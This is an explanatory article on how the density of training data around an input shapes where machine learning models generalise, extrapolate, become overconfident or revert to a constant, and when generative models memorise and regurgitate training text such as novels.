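# How data coverage decides where large models generalise and where they copy their training data

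## What does it mean for training data to cover an input?

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs match a set of examples. A spam filter learns from labelled emails, a weather model from decades of past weather, and a chatbot from a very large body of text. People then use the model on inputs that were not among the examples, and its ability to do well on them is called generalisation.

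The same model can be reliable on one new input and badly wrong on another, and it sometimes outputs passages of its training data almost word for word. A fairly natural explanation for both the uneven reliability and the copying is that some inputs have many training examples near them and others have very few. Coverage here means how well the training data fill the area around a given input.

Coverage depends on the training examples around an input, and not simply on whether the input itself was in the training data, because a model's answer to a new input mostly draws on examples that differ from it. Isola (2024), in *NN Generalization*, a lecture at MIT, compares a bad model to a filing cabinet that stores every training example with its answer and can't answer anything else. Neural networks are capable of memorising in this way. Isola reproduces results from 2017 in which Zhang and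 colleagues gave random labels to the pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One network fitted all the random labels and then scored about 10% on new pictures, which is chance. With the true labels, the same network again fitted its training set perfectly, but it also got 86% to 89% of new pictures right. Isola also gave the language model GPT-4o lists of 30 fruits drawn from a vocabulary of ten and asked how many were citrus. There are 10³⁰ such lists, so an exact match in the training text is very unlikely to explain a correct answer. GPT-4o was right all five times, though five trials is a small sample.

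### Inputs as points

A model receives only numbers. A colour photograph 224 pixels on a side has three values per pixel, and together they fix one point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, much as two numbers fix a point on a map. The state of the atmosphere is also a point in such a space. A global grid with a spacing of a quarter of a degree has about a million nodes, and a handful of quantities at each (temperature, pressure, wind) gives several million coordinates. For text, software first cuts a sentence into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model then assigns each token a list of numbers. Two inputs are close when their coordinates differ only slightly.

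Training examples come from some process, such as people taking pictures, people writing, or the climate. The training distribution gives the probability that this process produces each possible input. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers can't inspect this distribution directly and must build a model that approximates it from a finite sample. Density is probability per unit of volume, so training examples are close together in dense regions and few and isolated in sparse ones. An input is out-of-distribution if the process would rarely or never produce it. This differs from lying outside the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that encloses all the examples. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda, 2020) points out that a model may well predict better just outside the hull, near known examples,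 than in an empty region inside it.

Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, define the local coverage of an input x, written p_in(x), as the probability that a randomly drawn training example lands inside a ball of radius h around x. With P training examples, the expected number of neighbours inside the ball is P × p_in(x), and the probability of having none is (1 − p_in(x)) to the power P. With 10,000 examples, a point whose local coverage is one in a thousand should have about ten neighbours and will almost never have none. If its local coverage is one in a million, the ball is empty about 99% of the time.

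The true distribution is unknown, so Merger and Goldt estimate sparsity from the examples, using the average squared distance from a picture to its ten nearest neighbours. By this measure, airplanes and ships in CIFAR-10 are closer together than cars and trucks, probably because so many of them appear against plain blue. Sea and sky seem to determine which pictures are neighbours more than the vehicles do. Merger and Goldt acknowledge that their theory measures distance between raw pictures, while a trained network may use its own coordinates, in which different inputs are close. Any claim about coverage therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, and another choice can rank the same inputs differently.

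### Why distance is expensive

The number of examples needed for good coverage grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Barbiero and colleagues start with one variable that follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and count the samples within one standard deviation of the value 1.5. About 30% qualify. If a second, independent variable must fall in the same range, only about 9% qualify, because independent probabilities multiply. The share falls to 3% with three variables and under 1% with four. Barbiero and colleagues report an even faster drop, to 5%, 1% and nearly zero. An example counts as a neighbour only if it matches on every variable, so each added variable rules out more examples. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, gives the general rule that the density of the training data falls exponentially as the number of dimensions grows linearly.

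The amount of data needed to narrow the gaps between examples grows rapidly with the number of dimensions. Halving the sides divides a square into four smaller squares, a cube into eight smaller cubes, and a cube in d dimensions into 2 to the power d, so keeping one example in every cell takes 2 to the power d times as much data. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) uses a formula with the same scaling, in which the typical distance between nearest neighbours among P examples shrinks only as P to the power −1/d. Halving that distance takes 1,024 times as much data for d = 10 and about 10³⁰ times as much for d = 100. For the 150,528 dimensions of the photograph, the factor has more than 45,000 digits. At d = 100, a thousand times as much data brings the nearest example only about 7% closer.

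*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) gives a reason to care about the gap δ between a new input and the nearest training example. Suppose the model fits its training examples exactly, and neither its output nor the true answer can change faster than some fixed rate K as the input changes. The two agree at the nearest training example, and each can change by at most Kδ between there and the new input, so they end up at most 2Kδ apart. Under these assumptions, a small gap guarantees a small error. The model may still be right when the gap is large, but for some reason other than nearness.

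Models can learn from photographs despite these numbers, partly because real data don't fill the space. If you photograph a cup on a turntable, each picture has 150,528 values, but only the angle changes, so the pictures all lie along a single curve. The intrinsic dimension of a data set is the number of independent ways in which the data vary, and this is the d that belongs in the formula. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) defines it by how fast the distance between neighbouring points shrinks as the number of points grows.

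In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated the intrinsic dimension of standard image collections from the distances between pictures and their nearest neighbours. Their estimates were between 26 and 43 for ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, depending on how many neighbours they used, and between 7 and 13 for handwritten digits. As a check, they ran the method on dog pictures from an image generator with all but ten of its input values fixed at zero, and the estimate settled near ten.

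In a more telling experiment, Pope and colleagues varied intrinsic dimension and image size separately. They trained networks to tell generated basenjis from generated beagles. When they raised the intrinsic dimension by freeing more of the generator's input values, from 16 up to 128, the networks needed more training examples to reach a given accuracy. Enlarging the images from 16 to 256 pixels a side at the same intrinsic dimension made little or no difference. Real photographs followed roughly the expected order, though the curves crossed several times when there were few training examples.

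Intrinsic dimension makes the problem much smaller, but the amount of data needed is still enormous. At 26 dimensions, halving the gap takes 67 million times as much data, and at 43 nearly nine trillion times as much. So coverage can't only mean having a training example nearby. Theorists also consider how wholes are built from parts, and those parts from simpler parts. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of deep learning, argues that deep networks can avoid the exponential growth in the data needed when the function they have to learn breaks down into suitably simple pieces. If so, a model might be able to handle an input with no close neighbour in the training data, provided the data covers its pieces well. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* calls this a longstanding hypothesis and adds that a quantitative account is still missing.

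Barbiero and colleagues compared 109 classification data sets and found only weak links between accuracy on new examples and any measure of dimension, including intrinsic dimension. The data sets also differ in other ways, such as how hard their tasks are, so the comparison could easily hide an effect that appears when the task stays fixed. Still, the weak links mean that dimension alone is a poor guide to how well a model will do on a particular problem.

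### How language and diffusion models produce output

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) gives the example "The dog barked at the", after which "cat" may get a higher probability than "chair" or "moon". Training runs through vast amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. To generate text, a program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. If it always takes the most probable token, the same prompt should give the same output every time. If it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, the output varies, even though the weights stay the same. Chatbots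 go through further training, and the companies that run them may also filter their output.

A diffusion model, the design behind many image generators, learns to remove noise. During training, a program mixes random static into a picture, has the network predict the static, and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error of that prediction. It does this at many noise levels, from faint grain to almost pure static. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of it according to the network's prediction, so coarse shapes appear first and fine detail later. Lai and colleagues explain that the network has in effect learned which way to change a noisy picture to make it more probable. Many training pictures shape that direction in a dense region, but a single picture may dominate it where the data is sparse.

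### Learning, memorisation and regurgitation

All learning stores something about the training data, but "memorisation" means storing information about a particular training example beyond what general patterns would supply. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), written for lawyers, uses a stricter definition, which requires that someone could reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that example. Under both definitions, memorisation happens during training and is a property of the weights, while regurgitation happens later, when the model outputs the copy.

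Two novels show the difference between ordinary learning and regurgitation. Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* was in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta. When Lemley and Cooper gave the model the book's first few sentences, it continued in a plausible hard-boiled style, but with text that is not in the book. It did supply the hero's name, James Stark, which was not in the prompt, so it had retained at least one detail of the book. The same model produced a near-exact copy of all 304 pages of the first Harry Potter book when given a short snippet from its opening.

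When a model memorises a passage without regurgitating it, the copy never appears in its output. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) detects such memorisation by comparing the probability that a model gives to a training passage with the probabilities it gives to similar passages that it cannot have memorised, because they were not in its training data. For 50-token stretches of books, the same Llama model gave such outside text so little probability that the threshold for a sign of memorisation lay between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the book. A training passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ is above this whole range, although nobody could sample enough text to see the model produce it.

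The comparison also guards against the opposite mistake of treating easily guessed text as copied. OLMo 2 32B, a language model with public training data, correctly predicts the next ten tokens for about 7.5% of Wikipedia passages from its training data and about 1.8% of those from outside it. Cooper and colleagues conclude that roughly a quarter of the apparent copying is ordinary prediction.

### The claims to test

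If reliability depends on coverage, a model should make more errors on inputs with fewer training examples nearby. The smoothness argument gives some theoretical support for this prediction, at least over short distances. Good performance far from the training data would be evidence against it, unless the new inputs turned out to be close to the data in a better set of coordinates or to consist of familiar parts.

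The other claim is that thin coverage should lead a generative model to copy training examples where, with more data nearby, it would have produced something new. Merger and Goldt argue for this in image generators: many nearby examples let the model blend them, while it tends to retrieve an isolated example. At first sight, the two novels fit this claim poorly. Harry Potter is among the most quoted books in the world and *Sandman Slim* is far more obscure, yet Harry Potter was the one reproduced in full. Lemley and Cooper name repetition in the training data as a known cause of memorisation. Whether the novels contradict the claim therefore depends largely on whether a thousand copies of one passage count as dense coverage or as a single isolated example repeated a thousand times.

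## Why can a model be reliable in one direction and not in another?

A common rule of thumb is that a model predicts less well on inputs beyond its training examples (extrapolation) than on inputs between them (interpolation). The rule depends on what "between" means, and the usual definition is of little use in spaces with many dimensions. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) counts a new input as interpolation only if it lies in the convex hull of the training set, and finds that this almost never happens above about 100 dimensions.

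### The convex hull test

For a single variable, the convex hull is the interval from the smallest training example to the largest. For two, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the examples on a map. A point lies outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training example in some direction, meaning some weighted combination of the variables. A point can only be too low or too high on a single variable, but thousands of variables can be combined in so many ways that almost every new point is more extreme than all the examples in at least one direction.

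Balestriero and colleagues cite a 1988 theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost surely falls inside the convex hull of the examples if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d of them, and outside it if there are fewer. At d = 100, the threshold is about 11 trillion.

Balestriero and colleagues also checked real pictures, because photographs don't fill a ball evenly. They used small central patches and shrunken copies with up to 147 values each. The share of test pictures inside the hull fell exponentially as the number of values rose. They found the same in the internal coordinates of ResNet18, a network trained to recognise ImageNet photographs. With ten of its 512 coordinates, picked at random, 90% of ImageNet test pictures were inside the hull. The share fell to 26% with 20 coordinates and 1% with 30.

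The chance that a new point falls inside the convex hull of the training data depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the data, not on the data's intrinsic dimension. For example, pictures of a cup on a turntable all lie along one curve, but if the curve bends through many dimensions, most new pictures will be outside the hull of the old ones. Balestriero and colleagues concluded that successful networks extrapolate nearly all the time, so whether new points fall inside the hull doesn't indicate how well a model generalises.

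Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that they had looked for the hull in the wrong coordinates. Suppose two neurons respond to one quantity, each most strongly at its own preferred value, and two values of that quantity are the training examples. The hull of these examples is the interval between them, so it contains every intermediate value. If we plot one neuron's response against the other's, the intermediate values trace an arc that bows away from the straight line segment joining the two examples. That segment is now the hull, so all the intermediate values are outside it.

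To recover the simpler coordinates in real networks, Bonnasse-Gahot used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and is trained to rebuild the input from them. He applied it to the 128-neuron last hidden layer of small networks that classified handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 photographs. The original classifier still worked about as well when the layer was compressed to eight numbers, and sometimes to four. In those coordinates, the vast majority of test pictures lay inside the hull.

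Compression can create that result artificially, as Balestriero and colleagues had already shown with an example. No corner of a cube lies in the hull of the other corners, but plots no longer showed this after they reduced many-dimensional cubes to two dimensions with eight standard methods. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check answers part of this objection, since the classifier evidently didn't need the information the autoencoder discarded. Still, when each picture was compressed to 16 numbers instead of eight, only about half of the test pictures were inside the hull, so the result depends heavily on how many numbers the researcher chooses to keep.

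The 16-number version did allow a direct comparison. The pictures that the networks classified correctly were closer to their nearest training example than the ones they got wrong, both inside and outside the hull. When Bonnasse-Gahot predicted correctness from both distance and hull membership, distance accounted for most of the predictive power, and the effect of hull membership varied from case to case. The weakest networks on CIFAR-10 did not follow the pattern under some measures of distance, and small networks on two easy data sets are limited evidence. Barbiero and colleagues give the hull a larger role. In their comparison of data sets, the characteristics of the data seemed to predict accuracy fairly well inside the hull but much less well outside it.

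An input that fails the hull test is more extreme than every training example on at least one combination of coordinates. We can't tell from the test which combination that is, how far beyond the examples the input lies, or whether the right answer depends on that combination. In high dimensions nearly every input fails, including the ones the model gets right. A useful measure would have to treat directions separately, and for linear regression we can derive one in a few lines of algebra.

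### Trust by direction in linear regression

Suppose the true answer is a weighted sum of an input's features plus random noise, y = x'β + ε. Here x lists the features, β lists the true slopes, x'β means "multiply each feature by its slope and add up", and the noise ε has standard deviation σ. Put the n training inputs into a table X with one row each. Least squares chooses the slopes b that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible, and the solution is b = (X'X)⁻¹X'y. Substituting Xβ + ε for y gives

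b = β + (X'X)⁻¹X'ε.

The estimated slopes equal the true ones plus a term that comes entirely from noise in the training answers. At a new input x the prediction is therefore off by x'(b − β). This error averages zero over many training sets, and its variance is

σ² · x'(X'X)⁻¹x.

The matrix X'X measures how much the training inputs vary in each direction. Its inverse is small in directions where they vary a lot and large where they vary little, so predictions at the same distance from the average input can be reliable in one direction and very unreliable in another.

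For example, a linear model might be fitted to 1,000 examples with two unrelated features that both average zero, the first with a standard deviation of 1 and the second of 0.01. The standard error of a slope, which is the typical size of its error, is the noise's standard deviation divided by the feature's standard deviation and by the square root of the number of examples. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is about 0.03 for the first feature and 3.2 for the second. If both true slopes are 1, a unit step along the first feature changes the prediction by 1, give or take 0.03, but the same step along the second changes it by 1, give or take 3.2, and the model gets the sign wrong in about 38% of training sets. Estimating the second slope as precisely as the first would take ten million examples, or 1,000 examples in which the second feature varies a hundred times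 as much.

The example also shows why the hull is a poor guide to reliability. The largest value of the first feature among 1,000 examples is usually a little over 3. An input with 10 for the first feature and zero for the second is far outside the hull, but the standard error of the prediction is only 0.32. An input with zero for the first feature and 1 for the second is much closer to the average example, but the standard error is ten times as large.

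Thin directions are often combinations of features that look well covered one at a time. If two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9999, their difference (divided by the square root of 2 to keep the length of a step the same) has a standard deviation of 0.01. A model can then learn from the data what happens when both features rise together, but hardly anything about what happens when one rises alone. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a picture collection in which camels appear only in deserts. The collection may have plenty of pictures of camels and sand, but none of camels without sand. Weather records raise a similar problem, so storms stronger than any on record are a natural test of direction.

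All of this assumes that the true relation is a straight line. The variance formula accounts only for noise in the training answers, so if the relation starts to bend at a value of 5, the standard error of 0.32 at a value of 10 is far too small.

### Shrinking the thin direction

Least squares fits noise in a thin direction because nothing discourages it from large slopes. Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared slopes, to the quantity that it minimises. The solution becomes b = (X'X + λI)⁻¹X'y, where I is the matrix with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For unrelated features, the model keeps on average a fraction

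ns² / (ns² + λ)

of each true slope, where s is the feature's standard deviation. With a penalty of 1, this is 1,000/1,001 for the first feature and 0.1/1.1 for the second.

| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation in the training data | 1 | 0.01 |
| Standard error of the slope, least squares | 0.03 | 3.2 |
| Share of the true slope kept, ridge penalty of 1 | 99.9% | 9% |
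| Standard error of the slope, ridge penalty of 1 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

The penalty barely changes the first slope but shrinks the second nearly to zero. After a unit step in the thin direction, the least-squares model outputs mostly noise, while the ridge model hardly changes its prediction. The ridge model's typical error, including both the lost slope and the remaining noise, is smaller than the least-squares model's unless the true slope is larger than about 3.5.

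The ridge penalty does make the mistake harder to notice, though. If the least-squares model were trained on several fresh samples, its second slope would vary by about 3, which is an obvious warning. The ridge slopes would vary by only about 0.3 and would all be near zero, even if the true slope were 1. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they are right, since they may all leave out the same direction. The outputs of deep networks often drift towards a constant far from their training data, which may be a related effect.

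Changing a feature's units also changes ridge regression's predictions, but not those of least squares. If someone records the second feature in units a hundred times smaller, its standard deviation becomes 1 and ridge regression keeps 99.9% of the feature's slope. As with distance, whether a direction counts as thin depends partly on the coordinates.

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, worked out what happens when the training data doesn't vary in some directions. In one example, each input has 120 features and the answer depends strongly on 40 of them, weakly on 20 and not at all on the rest. When the training inputs varied only in the 40 strong directions, the error levelled off above zero no matter how many examples the model got. But with fewer than 60 examples, this narrower training set gave better results than one that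 varied in all 60 relevant directions, because a model with fewer slopes to learn needs fewer examples.

### From straight lines to curves

Kernel regression extends the same algebra to curved functions. A kernel is a formula for how similar two inputs are. The model's prediction is a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to all the training examples, with weights that fit the training answers under a ridge-type penalty. We can also write the model as a sum of basic shapes, called eigenfunctions. For inputs spread evenly around a circle, these shapes are waves. Each shape has an eigenvalue, η, which is typically large for slow waves and small for rapid ones.

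Canatar and colleagues calculated the average prediction after training on P examples. The model keeps a fraction

Pη / (Pη + κ)

of each shape in the true function, which is the ridge formula again with η in the role of the variance s². A thin direction is now a shape that the model can barely learn from the data it has. The number κ equals the ridge penalty plus an extra amount for shapes that the model has not yet learned, so some shrinkage can occur with no penalty at all. A lecture slide from Columbia University, in Columbia University's *Lecture 3*, gives the reason that the linear intuition survives: a function of this kind amounts to a list of coefficients, one per shape, and the model is linear in them.

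The average prediction depends only on the training distribution. The test distribution affects the error through what Canatar and colleagues call the overlap matrix, which records how large each shape is on the test inputs and which shapes are large together. A badly learned shape adds little error while it is small on the inputs people use, but the error grows if the inputs change and the shape becomes large.

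A model can also do better on a new distribution than on the one it was trained on, if the new one gives more weight to inputs where the model's errors are small. Using 1,000 handwritten eights and nines, Canatar and colleagues searched for the weighting of test pictures that would lower the predicted error most and the one that would raise it most. They then trained real networks with 2,000 units in each layer, and the measured errors followed the predicted curves for both weightings.

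Kernel regression also has guarantees when the test distribution is not too different from the training distribution. They use the density ratio, which is how many times more likely an input is in testing than in training. According to the Columbia slide, *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (2022) showed that the error stays bounded if this ratio is bounded and the kernel can represent the true function. *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025) adds that, with a suitable penalty, ordinary kernel regression then has a worst-case error as low as any method's. If the kernel cannot represent the true function, the method may not converge even to the best approximation the kernel allows.

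If we assume only that the function can't change too fast, we can estimate the answer for a new input by averaging the answers of all training examples within a distance h of it. *A new similarity measure for covariate shift with applications to nonparametric regression* (Pathak, Ma and Wainwright, 2022) studies this simple method. If the input's local coverage is p, about np of the n training examples are its neighbours, and averaging their answers leaves noise with a variance of about σ²/(np). With 1,000 examples and noise of standard deviation 1, a local coverage of 0.1 gives a standard error of about 0.1, while a local coverage of 0.001 leaves about one neighbour and a standard error near 1.

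Pathak and colleagues therefore average 1/p over the test inputs and call the result ρ. For a function that never changes faster than K per unit of distance and never exceeds M in size, the average squared error is at most a constant times

K²h² + (M² + σ²)ρ/n.

The K²h² term comes from using neighbours that are not exactly at x, and it grows with the size of the ball. The other term comes from having too few neighbours, so it shrinks as the ball grows. M appears because the method outputs zero when the ball is empty, which can be wrong by as much as M. Pathak and colleagues also proved that, for inputs on an interval, no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. If no input is more than ten times as likely in testing as in training, 1,000 training examples are about as useful as 100 examples from the test distribution.

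Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, extended this kind of theory to inputs with no upper limit, where earlier measures of mismatch become infinite. His measure depends on how much of the test distribution falls where the training density is low. He also found cases where combining old and new data reduces the error faster than using either alone.

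These results are consistent with the linear example, in which an input ten standard deviations out had a small error and no neighbours, because the two methods make different assumptions. If the model is a straight line, examples near zero can determine the answer at 10, as long as they vary along the right direction. A local average fails at 10 because there are no nearby examples to average. Stronger assumptions about the form of the answer let a model predict accurately farther from its data if they are correct, but make its distant predictions unreliable if they are wrong. Much of the disagreement about whether neural networks can extrapolate is about which assumptions they make.

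### How much of this holds for deep networks

The firmest results are for simplified networks. Under certain conditions on their starting weights and training, very wide networks behave like kernel regression with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel. Xu and colleagues used this to study networks with two layers of weights and ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. They proved that such a network learns a linear function correctly everywhere, even far from its data, if it has enough examples and the training distribution covers every direction from the origin.

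That condition is stricter than the one for linear regression. Without noise, linear regression in d dimensions needs only d examples that point in independent directions. Xu and colleagues' smallest sufficient set contains 2d examples, with one example and its exact opposite along each of d perpendicular directions. A ReLU network can bend at the origin, so examples on the positive side don't determine the slope on the negative side. In experiments with networks of various depths and widths, errors were small when the training data covered all directions, but much larger when one feature never changed or when some features took only negative values.

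*Exactness at Inference* (2026) cautions that this proof covers ReLU units and does not automatically extend to the smoother units in common use. The link to kernels is a further limit because the neural tangent kernel stays fixed during training, whereas practical networks also change their internal coordinates, which can make a thin direction thicker or a thick one thinner. Canatar and colleagues likewise restrict their theory of deep networks to the kernel regime, and their derivation uses a method from physics that is not fully rigorous.

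A more recent proof concerns the transformer, the design behind language models. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts that contain pairs of inputs and answers, all produced by one hidden list of slopes. The model has to work out the answer for a new input without changing its weights. During training, the lists came from two or more families, each a flat subspace of the possible lists. Kwon and colleagues then tested lists that combined the families, which training had zero probability of producing. A small ball around such a list contains no training tasks, so its local coverage is zero. The error still fell to the level of the noise when the prompts were long enough.

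The model failed by a predictable amount outside the span of the families, which is everything one can reach by adding and rescaling their members. If the new slopes are at an angle θ to the span, the expected squared error is q sin²θ + σ², where q is the number of dimensions in the span. The model ignores the part of the slopes that lies outside the span. At 90 degrees it does no better than a model that always answers zero, and at 30 degrees its error above σ² is a quarter as large. This is the limiting case of ridge shrinkage, with the directions to ignore learned from the training tasks. The proof applies to a single layer with a simplified attention mechanism, but a small six-layer version of GPT-2 gave matching curves in experiments.

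Ordinary deep networks have no such proof, but they do have a close counterpart of x'(X'X)⁻¹x. *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* (Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, 2019) discusses an older approximation in which the variance of a prediction is g'H⁻¹g. Here g lists how much the prediction changes when each weight changes slightly, and the matrix H describes how sharply the training error curves as the weights move. In linear regression g is simply x, and H is X'X up to a constant, so the linear formula is a special case. A deep network has many flat directions, in which its weights can move with almost no effect on the training error. If a prediction changes a lot along these directions, the training data do not determine it.

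Because H⁻¹ becomes unstable when there are flat directions, Madras and colleagues measured the part of g that lies along those directions. They compared this score with the disagreement among 20 networks that differed only in their random starting points. The correlation was between 0.50 and 0.87 on four ordinary tabular datasets, such as wine measurements. In a simpler test, they trained networks on a wavy curve with a gap in the middle of the data. The networks disagreed most beyond the two ends of the data and much less inside the gap, although they had no examples in either place. As with ridge regression, networks can agree on an answer without data to support it.

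The analogy is looser for the Mahalanobis distance, a popular check that uses only the inputs or a network's internal states. This distance measures how far an input lies from the average training example, in standard deviations along each direction. For features that average zero, its square is n times x'(X'X)⁻¹x. In the two-feature example, a unit step has a distance of 100 in the thin direction and 1 in the other. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same calculation for the internal states of language models.

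The check can be useful in practice. *SECURE-AI* (2026) applied it to a system that detects coughs in sound recordings. Among the recordings that the system labelled as coughs, a randomly chosen false alarm had a greater distance than a randomly chosen real cough about 86% of the time. Two methods based on the model's own probabilities did not clearly separate right answers from wrong ones.

But a distance computed from the inputs alone doesn't reflect what the model has learned to do with them. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) used the distance to screen a neural network that imitates a slow simulator of reactor accidents. The training average and spread came from 2.9 million reactor states, each described by ten physical variables. According to the paper, even a small distance can't rule out a large error, because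 every reactor state in a wrongly predicted accident may resemble the training data.

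## What does a model produce far from its data?

Where data coverage is thin, a model's output may be wrong, but we can't predict from that alone what the model will produce. Least squares and ridge regression respond differently to a step in a direction with little data, and neural networks vary even more. Some continue in a straight line, some drift towards one constant output, and language models may invent facts or repeat themselves.

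### Continuing in a straight line

The graph of a ReLU unit consists of two straight pieces that meet at a bend, so a network of these units computes a function made of straight pieces. With one input variable, the function has a finite number of bends, and beyond the last one it is a straight line.

Suppose a network has learned y = x² from examples between −1 and 1. At x = 1 the curve has a height of 1 and a slope of 2. If the network continues at that slope, it predicts 5 instead of 9 at x = 3, and 19 instead of 100 at x = 10. The error beyond x = 1 is (x − 1)², and a perfect fit between −1 and 1 does not reveal it.

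Xu and colleagues found that networks usually stop curving close to the data, although in principle the last bend could lie far outside it. They fitted straight lines to the predictions of trained networks outside the training range, along directions leading away from the origin. The fit was always above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect line. They also proved that, for very wide networks with two layers of weights, the slope approaches a fixed value, and its difference from that value shrinks at least as fast as one over the distance from the origin.

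Such networks can extrapolate correctly only if the true function is nearly straight in every direction from the origin. In the experiments, they failed on quadratic functions, cosines and square roots. With suitable training settings, they succeeded on the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which bends at the origin but is straight along any line from there.

Networks built from other units extrapolate in other shapes, and they did well where that shape matched the true function. Networks of tanh units, whose S-shaped response levels off at both ends, extrapolated a tanh function if the training range was wide enough, but did badly on other functions. Networks of units that square their input extrapolated a quadratic function with two layers but not with four, because repeated squaring produces higher powers.

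Xu and colleagues used this idea to make networks extrapolate on harder problems, such as finding the shortest path through a graph (a set of points joined by links). A standard method repeatedly adds the length of a link to a known distance and keeps the smallest total. If the architecture picks the smallest value, the network only has to learn the addition, which is linear. With suitable architecture and training data, their models predicted well on graphs with sizes and link lengths outside the training range.

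### High confidence on very large inputs

A classifier usually computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with softmax, a formula that depends only on the differences between scores. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that straight-line continuation makes ReLU classifiers overconfident. As we multiply almost any input by larger and larger numbers, the classifier's confidence in one class approaches 100%.

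Beyond the last bend, every score follows a straight line, so the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing, and confidence grows with it. With two classes, a gap of 0.5 gives 62% confidence. Scaling up the input until the gap is ten times as large raises the confidence to 99.3%, although the larger input contains no new evidence. The proof requires only that no two classes have scores with identical slopes, which is almost always true of a trained network.

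Hein and colleagues tested this by scaling up pictures of random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid pictures because their pixel values exceeded the maximum, and the proof does not directly cover inputs with such a limit. But when the researchers forced the values back into the valid range, ordinary networks still gave more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the pictures.

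The results for ordinary unfamiliar pictures were less extreme. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 95% on new CIFAR-10 pictures, 80% on photographs of house numbers, 74% on classrooms and 83% on noise. None of the unfamiliar pictures was meant to belong to any of the ten classes, so confidence should have fallen to about 10%, which is an equal probability for each class.

Hein and colleagues then added noise images to the training data and trained the network to assign them equal probabilities for all classes. During training, they altered the noise to make the network as overconfident as possible. This brought confidence on noise down to 10% without increasing the error on CIFAR-10. Confidence fell to 26% on house numbers but stayed at about 75% on classrooms, so training on one kind of unfamiliar input evidently does not prevent overconfidence on all the others. Scaling up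 the input could still push the network to 99.9% confidence, though the median multiplier needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

### Reversion to a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs become less like the training data, the outputs of many networks move towards a single constant. This constant is often close to the best guess someone could make without seeing the input. For a network trained to minimise squared error, that guess is the average training answer, while for a classifier it gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training set.

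Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight data sets and tested them on less familiar material, including sketches of objects that the network had seen in photographs, skin images from patients in other countries, blurred faces and product reviews by other users. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a small classifier to tell it apart from the training set. The easier the two sets were to tell apart, the closer the main network's predictions came to the constant. The trend held for three ways of measuring error and for both transformers and convolutional networks, a common design for images. It was probably exaggerated for the product reviews, because there they kept only the unfamiliar examples that the model had misclassified, and wrong answers tend to be less confident.

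They explain this by tracing the input through the network. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a weight matrix and adds fixed numbers called biases. After training, the matrices respond mainly to a few directions, largely those that training examples occupy. The internal values for an unfamiliar input lie partly outside those directions, so the multiplication shrinks them further at each layer. By the last layers, the result depends mostly on the biases, which are the same for every input.

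Kang and colleagues checked the steps of this account in networks trained on digits and on CIFAR-10. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the internal values in the later layers became smaller and overlapped less with the directions that the weights respond to. The output they calculated for a zero signal at a late layer was close to the best constant guess. In networks that also output an uncertainty estimate, that estimate was higher on unfamiliar inputs, so the outputs do not simply get smaller. The effect resembles ridge shrinkage, but it comes from the trained weights and needs no explicit penalty.

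There were exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered digits to mislead a classifier, its internal values grew and its outputs moved away from the constant. A network that estimates people's ages from their faces reverted to the constant when the pictures were blurred, but gave higher and higher ages when speckles of noise covered them. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

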